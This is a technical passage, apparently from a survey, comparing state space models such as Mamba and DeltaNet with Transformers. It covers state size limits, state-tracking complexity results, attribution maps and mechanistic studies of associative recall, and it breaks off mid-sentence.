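Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, works out which recurrent layers reduce to separate decays in one fixed set of coordinates. Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 all reduce this way. For Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues multiply the decay mask by a second, two-band matrix to account for the two-token write. DeltaNet does not reduce to separate decays, because its corrections are matrices and the result depends on the order in which the layer applies them. Its outputs are still weighted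 sums of earlier inputs, but the weight between two tokens depends on every key written between them and does not split into an address match and a decay.

### Where the match with a Transformer ends

The weights at "attic" sum to 0.4, and one of them is negative. A softmax over the same three dot products, without the √d scaling, would give 0.60, 0.13 and 0.27. Softmax attention always returns a weighted average of the stored values, whereas a Mamba-2 head can subtract a value or return almost nothing when no address matches. *Transformers are SSMs* presents the missing softmax as a possible advantage. The weights in a Transformer head must sum to 1, and trained models often put much of that weight on an uninformative token such as the first, a pattern known as an attention sink.

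Without the exponential, a head is worse at picking out one token among many. Suppose one stored key has a dot product of 10 with the query and 1,000 others have a dot product of 1. Softmax gives the matching token 89% of the weight, while plain dot products with no decay give it 1%. A Mamba-2 head can avoid this only if the other tokens' keys have dot products near zero with the query.

The mask also differs from attention in that its decays multiply. If the decay at "attic" were 0 instead of 0.5, the weights on "lamp" and "in" would be zero in that row and every later one. Real decays never reach zero, but they can get close. After a decay of e⁻¹⁰, a later token would need a read vector about 22,000 times larger to restore the old contribution, and this would magnify newer material at the same address just as much. A Transformer scores every cached key afresh for each query, so a token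 that had almost no weight for a thousand steps can get nearly all the weight at the next.

The size of the state also limits which matrices are possible. For any point in a text, the block of weights that connects earlier inputs to later outputs has rank at most N, because every connection in it passes through the N numbers that each channel holds at that point. With N = 128, at most 128 of the block's rows can be linearly independent, however long the text is.

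Softmax attention has no such limit. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the score between tokens i and j is i × j. Every row of scores is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1. After the softmax, its rank equals the number of tokens. A recurrent state of fixed size therefore cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly on texts of every length. This is because exp(q·k) expands into an infinite series of powers of q·k, and each higher power needs more coordinates to store. The proof does not rule out a good approximation on ordinary text, and *Transformers are SSMs* lists several methods that approximate the exponential with a limited number of coordinates.

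### Close relatives with different memories

Despite these differences, there are good reasons to consider the two architectures closely related. *Transformers are SSMs* proves that any masked attention of this kind that has a fast recurrent form must be a state space model. The relationship has also been useful in practice, since Mamba-2 borrowed the Transformer's head structure and methods for splitting a model across chips. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a continuum between the two formulations. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) note in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that several attention models have dropped or replaced the softmax with comparable results.

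Ali and colleagues go further and state a theorem that one channel of a Mamba layer can express every function that a single attention head can. The rank argument rules this out for exact softmax attention when the state size is fixed, so the theorem has to be read more narrowly.

A program that computes the matrix form keeps B and x for every token, much like a key-value cache, while one that runs the recurrence keeps only the state. Both produce identical outputs, so the separate records in the matrix form are redundant. Softmax attention needs its separate records because a later query can distinguish among them in ways that no fixed-size sum preserves. The duality therefore shows that attention without a softmax has the memory of a state space model, but it does not show that Mamba has the memory of a Transformer. The title *Transformers are SSMs* is broader than this result, and the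 paper's first footnote restricts the connection to "certain flavors of attention".

### Three ways to map influence between tokens

Researchers have long used attention weights to suggest which words a Transformer relied on, and the matrix form makes similar maps possible for Mamba.

Ali and colleagues computed the matrix for each channel of Mamba-1 layers and called the results hidden attention matrices. A model of width 2,560 has 5,120 of these per layer, so the researchers average them. To follow influence through several layers, they add an identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream, to each layer's average and multiply the results together. Another version multiplies the attention weights by gradients, which measure how strongly each layer's output affects the score of a chosen answer.

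On short passages, the attention maps from a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a similar Pythia model looked alike, and links between distant tokens appeared mostly in the deeper layers. But the Mamba maps showed rescaled absolute values, which hides negative weights and exaggerates columns with little activity.

Ali and colleagues ran a stricter test on image classifiers. They blacked out pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With the gradient version, removing the most relevant pixels first gave 16.6% for Mamba and 15.4% for a Transformer, where lower is better. Removing the least relevant first gave 39.6% and 48.1%, where higher is better. Ali and colleagues suggest that the Mamba model may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, so these numbers don't rank the architectures.

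Hidden attention covers only the recurrence. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the matrix to include the short convolution and the output gate. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) also follows each token through the whole block, but keeps its contribution to the output as a vector. Adding up these vectors over all earlier tokens should give back the block's output. The length of each vector can serve as a simple score.

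The SiLU function after the short convolution prevents an exact rewrite, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM applies SiLU to each part separately, which introduces an error. In one 48-layer model, this error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without this SiLU eliminated the error and lowered translation quality only from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard scale.

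Pitorro and Treviso validated LaTIM on tasks where they knew which tokens should matter. They trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend on its original and its neighbours. They also fine-tuned larger models to translate German into English and compared the maps with human judgements of which words correspond.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's output score among the inputs, moving backwards layer by layer. The shares, called relevance, should add up to the same total at every layer, a principle called conservation. The basic form of this method violates conservation at three places in a Mamba block, and MambaLRP fixes each of them.

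- SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
- The recurrence multiplies its input and state by factors that themselves depend on the input. MambaLRP treats the decay, write and read factors as constants.
- The output gate multiplies two quantities that both come from the same token, which doubles the relevance. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant.

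Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method by altering words in order of relevance and tracking the score of the predicted class. They measured the gap between the results of starting with the least relevant words and starting with the most relevant. On film reviews, the gap was 1.978 for a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Leaving out the repair to the recurrence reduced it to 0.577, while leaving out the gate or SiLU repair reduced it much less. In another test, the tokens rated most relevant were those at the position of a passkey hidden in a long text.

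The table compares the methods. The film-review scores are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and come from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. The rest come from Pitorro and Treviso.

| | Film reviews (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-1 (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 (higher is better) | Word alignment error, Mamba-1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention alone | – | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
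| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 0.22 | – | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, by vector length | – | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Each team's method scored best in that team's own tests. MambaLRP did far better than hidden attention on film reviews but worse on copying, so a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a faithful map on another. The alignment comparison also favours LaTIM, because it uses LaTIM's best single layer but combines all the layers for MambaLRP. LaTIM's error rose to 0.69 when its layers were combined too.

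### Influence is not content

These maps estimate which tokens influenced an output, not what the state contains. In the worked example, suppose "attic" had the read address (0, 1) instead of (1, −0.5). Its weight on "lamp" would be zero, so a map would leave "lamp" blank. The state would still be (1.5, 2.8), with 0.9 of the first number coming from "lamp", and the next token could read that contribution.

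The maps also reveal little about which tokens erase earlier information. When a token with a large gate erases information from earlier tokens, the weights on those tokens shrink, but nothing in the erasing token's own column marks it as the cause. MambaLRP excludes this influence by design, because it treats the decay as constant. Above the bottom layer, a column represents a position in the text, whose vector may already contain information from other words. Maps of Transformers also have this last problem.

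Pitorro and Treviso gave Mamba-2 models texts of 1,024 tokens containing two keys, each with its own number, and asked for one of the numbers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered correctly 81.7% of the time for the first key and 43.6% for the second. The LaTIM map showed consistently greater focus on the first key, which fits the errors. But the map can't show whether the second number had faded from the state or was still there and the model failed to read it. Attention knockout, which blocks chosen entries of the matrix and reruns the model, can test whether a connection matters, but it too acts on the attention weights, so a researcher has to examine the state itself to find out whether the number was still there.

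## What can be proved about storage and state tracking

The recurrent state can retain a number from early in a text only if it has room for it, and a simple counting argument limits how much it can hold. Suppose a model carries b bits from one token to the next, including its short buffer of recent inputs. Those bits have at most 2ᵇ possible settings, so among more than 2ᵇ different texts, at least two must leave the model with the same setting. From then on, the model treats those two texts identically, whatever words come next.

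### Copying a text word for word

Copying a random text tests this limit directly, because the model needs every token. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are Dᴸ texts of length L. When the model starts writing its copy, it has only the b bits, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. Its chance of copying a random text correctly is therefore at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. Jelassi and colleagues proved this bound in 2024, in the research behind the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me*. It falls below one half once L × log₂ D exceeds b + 1, and each additional token in the text divides the bound by D.

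Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a Transformer with two layers can copy very long texts. At each position, the first layer collects the last n tokens. The second layer finds the earlier place where the same n tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed them. The copy can contain an error only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the text. For a random text of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D tokens, the probability of such a repeat is at most L²/Dⁿ. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of 100,000 tokens and n = 4, this bound is about one in 600 million.

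The width of this Transformer only needs to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, while a recurrent state must grow in proportion to the length. The counting argument also applies to the Transformer, but its cache grows with every token, so it always has enough possible settings.

For real models the counting limit is very high. The state of Mamba-2 2.7B contains 41.9 million numbers, or 671 million bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the state could in principle hold about 43 million tokens. The Mamba-2 model that often missed the second of two numbers in a text of 1,024 tokens was far below a limit of this kind.

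Reaching the limit would require a different setting of the bits for every possible text, and a way to decode each one. Mamba-2's additive writes and dot-product reads fall far short of this, and rounding destroys fine detail at every step. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer recurrent design, attributes the weak retrieval of such models to associations that overwrite one another when there are too many. Experiments are needed to find how many facts a state of a given size holds in practice.

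### Knowing the question before the text

The storage a model needs also depends on which questions it may have to answer. Suppose a text places each of 1,000 objects in one of eight rooms, and a question about the location of one object follows. There are 8¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. If two of them left the model in the same state, it would give the same answer about an object that they place in different rooms, and one of those answers would be wrong. The state therefore needs at least 3,000 bits for the model to always answer correctly.

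If the question comes before the text, 14 bits are enough: ten to identify the object, three for its room and one to record whether the object has appeared yet. The state doesn't need to keep anything else from the text. Repeating the text after the question has a similar effect, because the state already holds the question when the model reads the text a second time.

A Mamba model can use this only above its bottom layer, after a lower layer has brought information about the question into the residual stream vector at "lamp". A higher layer can then write "lamp" strongly and other objects weakly. The order matters less for storage in a Transformer, which caches an entry for every object either way.

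### Two problems that need almost no storage

Some tasks require storing only a few bits, but state space models still can't do them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studies state tracking, in which a model reads a series of updates to a situation and must work out the final situation.

A simple example of state tracking is a light switch. The input is a string of zeros and ones, where 1 flips the switch and 0 leaves it alone. The final position depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even (the string's parity), which takes one bit to track.

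A harder example uses five cups in a row. Each token names a way of rearranging them, and the model must give the final order. There are 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to store the current one. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements S5, and the task is the S5 word problem. (S5 has no connection with the S4 layer, despite the name.)

The final position of a switch depends only on how many times it is flipped, but the final arrangement of a row of cups also depends on the order of the swaps. If the cups start as A, B, C, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

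Merrill and colleagues show that the cup problem also arises in more familiar tasks. The line "x, y = y, x" in a program is a swap, and so is a sentence in which Alice and Carl trade coins. For chess, they found a sequence of twelve legal moves that exchanges two black pieces and leaves everything else as it was. Any list of swaps can therefore be translated into a list of chess moves, so a model that could track every game could also track the cups. This result applies when each move is written only as its starting and ending squares. Standard notation also includes the piece, which may make the task easier.

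### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists use Boolean circuits to measure how much of a computation has to happen in sequence. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each compute something simple from ones and zeros. Gates at the same level can work in parallel, so the number of levels, called the depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

Two classes of problems matter here. In both, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input.

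- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Their gates can take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Parity is in TC0. For every k, one threshold gate tests whether the string has at least k ones. The count is exactly k if gate k outputs 1 and gate k + 1 outputs 0, and a final gate checks whether this holds for some odd k. The circuit's depth stays the same however long the string is.

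The cup problem is in NC1. A circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, so 1,024 of them reduce to one in ten rounds. Nobody knows how to do this in constant depth. Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into the S5 problem, so a constant-depth solution would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements break down into a few stages in which order doesn't matter, and circuits in TC0 can handle each stage by counting.

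### Why S4 and Mamba stay within TC0

A Mamba layer updates its state once per token, which looks like a chain as long as the text. Merrill and colleagues prove that the chain can collapse. They start from the unrolled form of the state:

h_t = Σ_s (Ā_t ⋯ Ā_{s+1}) B̄_s x_s

Here Ā_s is the matrix that multiplies the old state at token s. A circuit can compute all these matrices at once, because each depends only on its own token's input. Adding up many numbers is also in TC0. The only difficulty is the product of matrices in brackets.

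In S4 every Ā is the same, so the product is a power of one fixed matrix. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 every Ā is diagonal, so the product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. Both calculations are in TC0. A model with a fixed number of layers stacks a fixed number of these circuits, so it is also in TC0. The proof allows the number of bits per value to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It assumes that the unrolled sum and the recurrence give the same result, though rounding can make them differ slightly.

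Therefore, unless TC0 = NC1, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem at every length. Earlier work proved the same for Transformers. A traditional recurrent network can solve it with one layer.

The result extends to matrices that all become diagonal in one fixed set of coordinates. Rochau puts Mamba-3 in this group, although its matrices have complex entries and Merrill and colleagues state the theorem for real ones. The delta rule is not in this group. Mishra and colleagues list Gated DeltaNet among the models that the theorem limits, but its update matrix is neither fixed nor diagonal.

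### The separation is still a conjecture

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) says that proving even one explicit problem needs more than polynomially many gates in TC0 is a central open problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still assumes the separation.

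The same month, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. For ordinary circuits of unrestricted depth, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) obtains a bound just above linear size for certain problems. Neither result settles the question about TC0.

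Some Transformers are limited whether or not the conjecture holds. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a proof that Transformers with constant precision, rounded at every operation, are in AC0. AC0 is TC0 without threshold gates, and complexity theorists proved decades ago that it does not contain parity. The cup problem includes parity as a special case, since a text can consist entirely of "swap the first two cups" and "do nothing". These Transformers therefore cannot solve either problem at every length.

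### Parity, positive decay and rotation

The released forms of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also fail at parity, although parity is in TC0. Consider a string of ones. Every token is the same, so each coordinate of the bottom layer's state soon follows the same rule at every step:

h_t = a h_{t−1} + b

Here a is the decay, between 0 and 1, and b is the amount each token adds. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a state that starts at zero, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. Odd and even counts are easy to distinguish at first, but the gap between successive states halves with every token. In a standard 16-bit format, the state is exactly 2 from the twelfth token onwards.

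The same thing happens with other values of a and b. Because a is not negative, each coordinate moves in only one direction. Rounding to the nearest available number never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can't make the coordinate reverse direction. With finitely many values available, the coordinate eventually stops changing. The layer's output then becomes constant, so the next layer receives a constant input and its state settles in the same way. After enough ones, the model gives the same answer for odd and even counts. These models therefore also fail at the cup problem at finite precision, and proving this doesn't require the conjecture about TC0.

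A rotation can solve parity with two coordinates. The start of the text writes (1, 0) to the state, each 1 turns the state by π (half a circle), and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the string 1101, the first coordinate starts at 1 and becomes −1, 1, 1 and −1. A negative result means the string has an odd number of 1s. Turning by π multiplies the state by −1, which Mamba-3 can do because its rotation depends on the token.

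The construction needs accurate parameters. If training produced an angle of 3.14 instead of π, the error would reach a quarter turn after about 986 ones, and the answers would be wrong. Multiplying the stored value by 0.999 at each token would reduce it to 37% after 1,000 tokens, although its sign would still be readable. Rotating a pair of coordinates by two angles gives the same result in either order, so a layer of such rotations can count but can't by itself track the cups.

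### Reflections and the delta rule

The delta rule can do more because the result of its updates can depend on their order. Without decay, it multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ. This matrix scales the state by 1 at right angles to the key k and by 1 − β along k. These factors are its eigenvalues, and neither is negative when β is in its usual range. Grazzi and colleagues proposed extending that range to 2 so that the eigenvalue along k can reach −1.

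Suppose a state has two rows that contain 3 and 5, and k = (1, −1)/√2. The update gives (4, 4) when β = 1, which erases the difference between the rows, and (5, 3) when β = 2, which swaps them. If five rows hold the contents of five cups, one step with β = 2 can swap the contents of any two cups.

Some rearrangements take more than one swap. Moving each of five cups one place along, with the last going to the front, takes four. To handle such rearrangements, DeltaProduct, a 2025 design by Siems, Grazzi and others, performs several delta-rule steps per token. Mishra and colleagues report that k − 1 steps per token are enough for the rearrangements of k objects. Adding layers can also help, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that Gated DeltaNet with enough layers and β up to 2 can solve every state-tracking problem with finitely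 many states.

The same paper sorts these problems into four levels, using assignments in a computer program as examples. The table lists its results and the earlier results it collects.

| Level | Example | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | Let x be 4 | Transformers with fixed precision |
| A value that later text replaces | Set x to 4, then to 2 | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1; some cases for Transformers with more precise attention |
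| A value computed from itself | Add 5 to x, as on a clock face; parity | An idealised Transformer whose attention averages the best matches |
| Values that change places | Swap x and y; the five cups | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 |

These limits depend on whether the arithmetic is exact. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, with exact multiplication, a linear recurrence with non-negative eigenvalues cannot recognise even-length strings of one repeated symbol. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 that recognises them by using rounding errors to make the state alternate. The construction doesn't work for Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, because their state coordinates don't mix.

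### What the stronger updates cost in training

Training on long texts is fast only if a program can process many positions at once. Linear updates allow this because two steps combine into one of the same form:

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A program can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then merge the results. This also works when each a is a matrix, as long as the program keeps the matrices in order. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

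Allowing negative eigenvalues in DeltaNet adds almost no computation, because it only widens the range of β and leaves the form of the update unchanged. In DeltaProduct, the recurrent computation grows in proportion to the number of steps per token, so using four steps requires four times as many updates.

Merrill and colleagues tried the more general option of computing a full matrix from each token. To prove that this can solve the cup problem, they write each token's effect directly into its matrix. For a state with 128 coordinates, such a matrix has 16,384 entries instead of the 128 on a diagonal, and multiplying two of them in the standard way takes about two million multiplications. Long products of general matrices can also grow or shrink out of control. In DeltaNet, the old state cannot grow when β is at most 2, because both eigenvalues stay between −1 and 1.

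Nonlinear recurrence is the hardest option to compute efficiently. A basic nonlinear network computes h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + x_t), where W is a learned matrix. Two such steps do not combine into one of the same form, so the program must compute the states one at a time. Some methods guess all the states at once and correct them repeatedly, but Mishra and colleagues argue that these methods either need too much memory at scale or restrict W so severely that the network loses much of its power.

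M²RNN, Mishra and colleagues' own design, keeps the sequential computation but improves what happens at each step. In older nonlinear recurrent networks the state is a vector, and the size of W grows with the square of the vector's length. M²RNN instead uses a matrix as its state and writes outer products to it, as Mamba-2 does, but applies a nonlinear function at every step. Because M²RNN is slow to train, Mishra and colleagues also tested language models in which only one of the recurrent layers is an M²RNN layer. They report that this gave most of the improvement with little effect on training speed.

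### How long the unseen chain of steps can get

These results show that the recurrence adds memory without adding a chain of dependent steps that grows with the text. A Mamba-2 model with 64 layers can carry information across 100,000 tokens, but the circuit that reproduces its output is about as deep as the one for 100 tokens. A Transformer's longest chain of dependent steps also depends on its number of layers.

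A chain of computation steps can still grow if the model writes out intermediate results. If it writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it can read that order back and work out only one swap at a time. The theorems concern computation that the model does not write down, not these steps, which anyone can read.

Other recurrences allow a longer hidden chain of dependent steps. For the cup problem, DeltaNet with β up to 2 can do work that requires about ten rounds of pairwise combination for 1,024 tokens and twenty for a million. A nonlinear recurrent layer that processes tokens one at a time performs a million dependent steps for a million tokens. These figures describe how the layers compute, but they don't establish that training would make a language model use the extra steps for anything like reasoning.

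### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The impossibility results concern texts of every length, but a real model only reads texts up to some maximum length. For any fixed maximum, a model with enough layers can solve the cup problem, for example if each layer combines neighbouring swaps in pairs. The theorems don't give the length at which a particular 64-layer model must fail.

These results also concern the worst case, and ordinary text is often easier. A story may repeat where the lamp is, so the model doesn't have to work through every earlier move. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) trains models on programs that swap variables and occasionally print some of their values. It avoids printing all the values because a model could then ignore everything before the printout.

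Positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and colleagues found that Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer inputs even on a problem that is in TC0. Training does sometimes find the construction from the proofs. In a DeltaNet trained on the swapping programs, Siems and colleagues found a single head that consistently set β to about 2, and restricting that head's range made the model worse at tracking.

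All the problems so far also assume that the text states every update. Siems and colleagues consider programs that leave some updates unstated, such as one that swaps two variables if a random number is below 0.5. The best a reader can do is keep a belief state, the probability of each possible arrangement given the text so far. When a printout rules out some arrangements, the reader sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

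Rescaling means dividing by a sum that depends on the state, which a linear recurrence can't do at each step. Without the division, it can still keep the right proportions, but the numbers shrink. Suppose two variables start in a known order, and the program repeatedly swaps them with probability 1/2 and then prints a value showing that they are in their original order. The state goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) after the first possible swap and to (0.5, 0) after the first printout. Each further round halves it again, and after 25 rounds it is zero in a common 16-bit format, even though the correct belief after every printout is (1, 0). Siems and colleagues prove that such sequences make the natural linear representation shrink exponentially. A nonlinear recurrence can avoid this shrinkage by rescaling at every step.

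## Small trained models: how recall from a fixed-size state works

Proofs about what a state could hold leave open how a trained model actually fills and searches it. Researchers have answered this most fully for associative recall, using models small enough to take apart. The input is a list of pairs followed by one of the keys:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The correct next token is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The letters are keys, the numbers are values, and the final C is the query. A program draws new pairs for every example, so a model can't learn during training that C goes with 3. It has to store the pairs as it reads and look one up at the end. A model needs the same ability to complete "The lamp is in the" after reading where Mara left the lamp.

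Koren and colleagues note that performance on this task correlates strongly with language modelling performance, so it can be used to compare architectures with little compute. Many studies use a variant called multi-query associative recall, in which the model must recall several values from the same list.

### Where a model joins a key to its value

Two models can reach the same accuracy by different methods. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to distinguish these methods. They trained two-layer models of several designs, with widths from 16 to 256, on lists of 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values.

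They then corrupted the key that the query asks about, which in the example means replacing the first C with another letter. The model can no longer know the answer. At the input to the second layer, they put back the original vector at a single position and checked whether the answer returned. There are three possibilities:

- If restoring the vector at "3" works, the first layer has already copied information about C into the vector for 3, and the second layer looks it up there.
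- If restoring the final C works, the first layer has already found the answer.
- If restoring the first C works, the second layer does the whole job.

The table gives the probability that models of width 256 assigned to the correct answer. The Based design alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| | Attention | Based | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.3% | 84.8% |
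| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Restored at the key | 5.3% | 8.3% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Restored at the value | 100.0% | 98.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Restored at the query | 4.3% | 7.1% | 90.3% | 84.7% |

Attention stores the pair at the value token and looks it up in the second layer, a method called induction. It needs two layers because the first layer's cached key for "3" contains no information about C, so a query for C can find the earlier C but not the "3" after it. Mamba stores and retrieves the pair in its first layer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. The one exception was a Mamba of width 32, which retrieved the answer in its second layer.

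The difference also holds in models with a single layer. A one-layer Mamba of width 256 answered 96.25% of queries correctly (the two-layer version answered 91.25%), while a one-layer attention model failed.

### What the short convolution contributes

A Mamba layer can do both steps because it has a short convolution before its state update. Arora and colleagues trained versions with shorter filters and found that Mamba still learned the task when the filter covered two tokens. Accuracy was close to zero when the filter covered only one token or when they removed the convolution.

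They also patched the output of the convolution inside the layer. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about C was at the next key, F, rather than at "3", where they had expected it. A four-token filter at F covers C, "3" and F, so the layer can write the whole pair from there. A two-token filter covers both C and "3" only when it is at "3".

The convolution matters less when keys and values are not adjacent. Arora and colleagues tested this with a task they call associative treecall, in which an artificial grammar generates strings with a tree structure. The model sees a symbol and must name its parent in the tree, which can be at varying distances. Their English analogy is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John.

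Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every width. Without its convolution, it still scored 93.4% at width 256, and patching showed that it then used two-layer induction, like a Transformer. But the grammar makes some answers more likely than others, so models can get part of their score by memorising which answers are likely. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs out of training, every design was much less accurate on those pairs. Attention at width 256 scored 68.1% on them, compared with 95.6% on pairs included in training.

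### Failure to learn and lack of room

Researchers disagree about whether Mamba needs the convolution even for ordinary associative recall. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained more than 3,000 models and found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters. With a well-chosen rate, a one-layer Mamba reached 99% accuracy with its convolution and 98% without it. Adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its accuracy from 2% to 99%.

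In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained one-layer models, each with a state of 1,024 numbers, on lists of 32 pairs. Their Mamba-2 layer reached 59% with a convolution and 15% without one, and trying other learning rates raised the 15% only to 17%. Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose from 52% to 87% with a better learning rate, while the version with a convolution reached 99.9%. Easier training therefore seems to explain more of the convolution's benefit in some designs than in others.

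A full Mamba layer might manage without a convolution because its decay varies with the token. If a layer has neither a convolution nor decay, its state is a plain sum of contributions from single tokens, so "C 3 F 9" and "C 9 F 3" leave the same state and the pairing is lost. Varying decay makes the state depend on the order of the tokens, which gives the layer some way to record the pairing.

Poor recall can come from training rather than from a state that is too small. In a copying test by Okpekpe and Orvieto, a Mamba with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 scored 16%, while one with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 scored 100%. Both had about 150 million parameters. If the two had the same state size N, the 24-layer model had the larger total state. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* found that Mamba learns recall substantially more easily when its parameters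 are initialized so that its layers behave more like attention.

Boesch and Wee found that models that could recall from 32 pairs scored no better than chance when given only four pairs followed by a stretch of distracting tokens. They then trained the same architecture with the query close to the pairs at first and gradually moved it further away. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%, although only seven of ten training runs succeeded.

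### The recall circuit, step by step

To work out what a successful model does, Koren and colleagues started with a one-layer Mamba that had learned lists of 16 key-value pairs, then trained versions with more and more parts removed. Accuracy stayed at 100% without decay, the output gate, or the SiLU function after the convolution, and with a convolution filter of only two tokens. With a filter of one token, it fell to 6%, or about 1 in 16, because the model still picked a value from the list but could no longer match it to the key.

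The remaining model is linear attention with a two-token convolution in front of it. It handles "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" as follows.

1. The model turns each token into a code, a vector of D numbers, where D is the width of the model.
2. At "3", the convolution places the code for C next to the code for 3.
3. The layer compresses the code for C to N numbers and uses the result as the write address B. It writes the code for 3 at that address.
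4. The state adds up the outer products of all such addresses and values.
5. At the final C, the layer compresses the code for C in the same way and uses it as the read address. This returns every stored value, weighted by how well its key matches C.
6. The model compares the result with the code of every token in the vocabulary and outputs the best match.

The convolution also forms pairs that are never queried. At "F", for example, it joins 3 to F, so the layer could store F at the address for 3. Trained models mostly avoid this problem by encoding keys and values in separate directions, so a query for a key retrieves almost nothing from such pairs.

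This circuit is hard to confirm in a trained model because, as in S4, different matrices can produce identical behaviour. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied all the matrices along each path through the layer, which removes these differences. In trained linear models, the products had almost exactly the predicted structure: the query interacted only with the token before each stored value, and only the value itself affected the output.

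### Why nearly orthogonal codes are enough

Only N addresses can be exactly orthogonal to each other, so the compressed circuit uses addresses that are nearly orthogonal, as random codes are.

If each code has N entries, each set to +1/√N or −1/√N by a coin toss, the dot product of a code with itself is exactly 1. The dot product of two different codes is a sum of N terms, each +1/N or −1/N at random. Its average is zero and its variance is N × 1/N² = 1/N, so its typical size is 1/√N, or 0.1 when N = 100.

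Many such codes can coexist with little overlap. The probability that two of them overlap by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−Nε²/2). A vocabulary of V tokens has fewer than V²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed this overlap is below V² exp(−Nε²/2). Once N exceeds 4 ln V / ε², the expected number is less than 1, so some set of V codes has no such pair. With N = 128, nearly 3,000 codes can fit without any two overlapping by more than 0.5. This is a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on compressing vectors while preserving their dot products.

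### Why interference grows with the number of facts

Suppose the state holds F pairs, with compressed key codes kᵢ and value codes vᵢ. For a query with code q, the score of a candidate answer with code u is

score(u) = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q)(vᵢ · u)

For the correct answer, the matching pair contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Every other pair contributes the product of two small overlaps, one between codes of N numbers and one between codes of D numbers. This product is as likely to be positive as negative, and its variance is 1/N × 1/D. The variances add, so F pairs produce interference with variance of about F/(ND). The typical interference therefore grows with the square root of F, while the correct signal stays at 1.

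A wrong candidate also gets a contribution from the matching pair, because its code overlaps slightly with that of the correct value. This adds 1/D to the variance:

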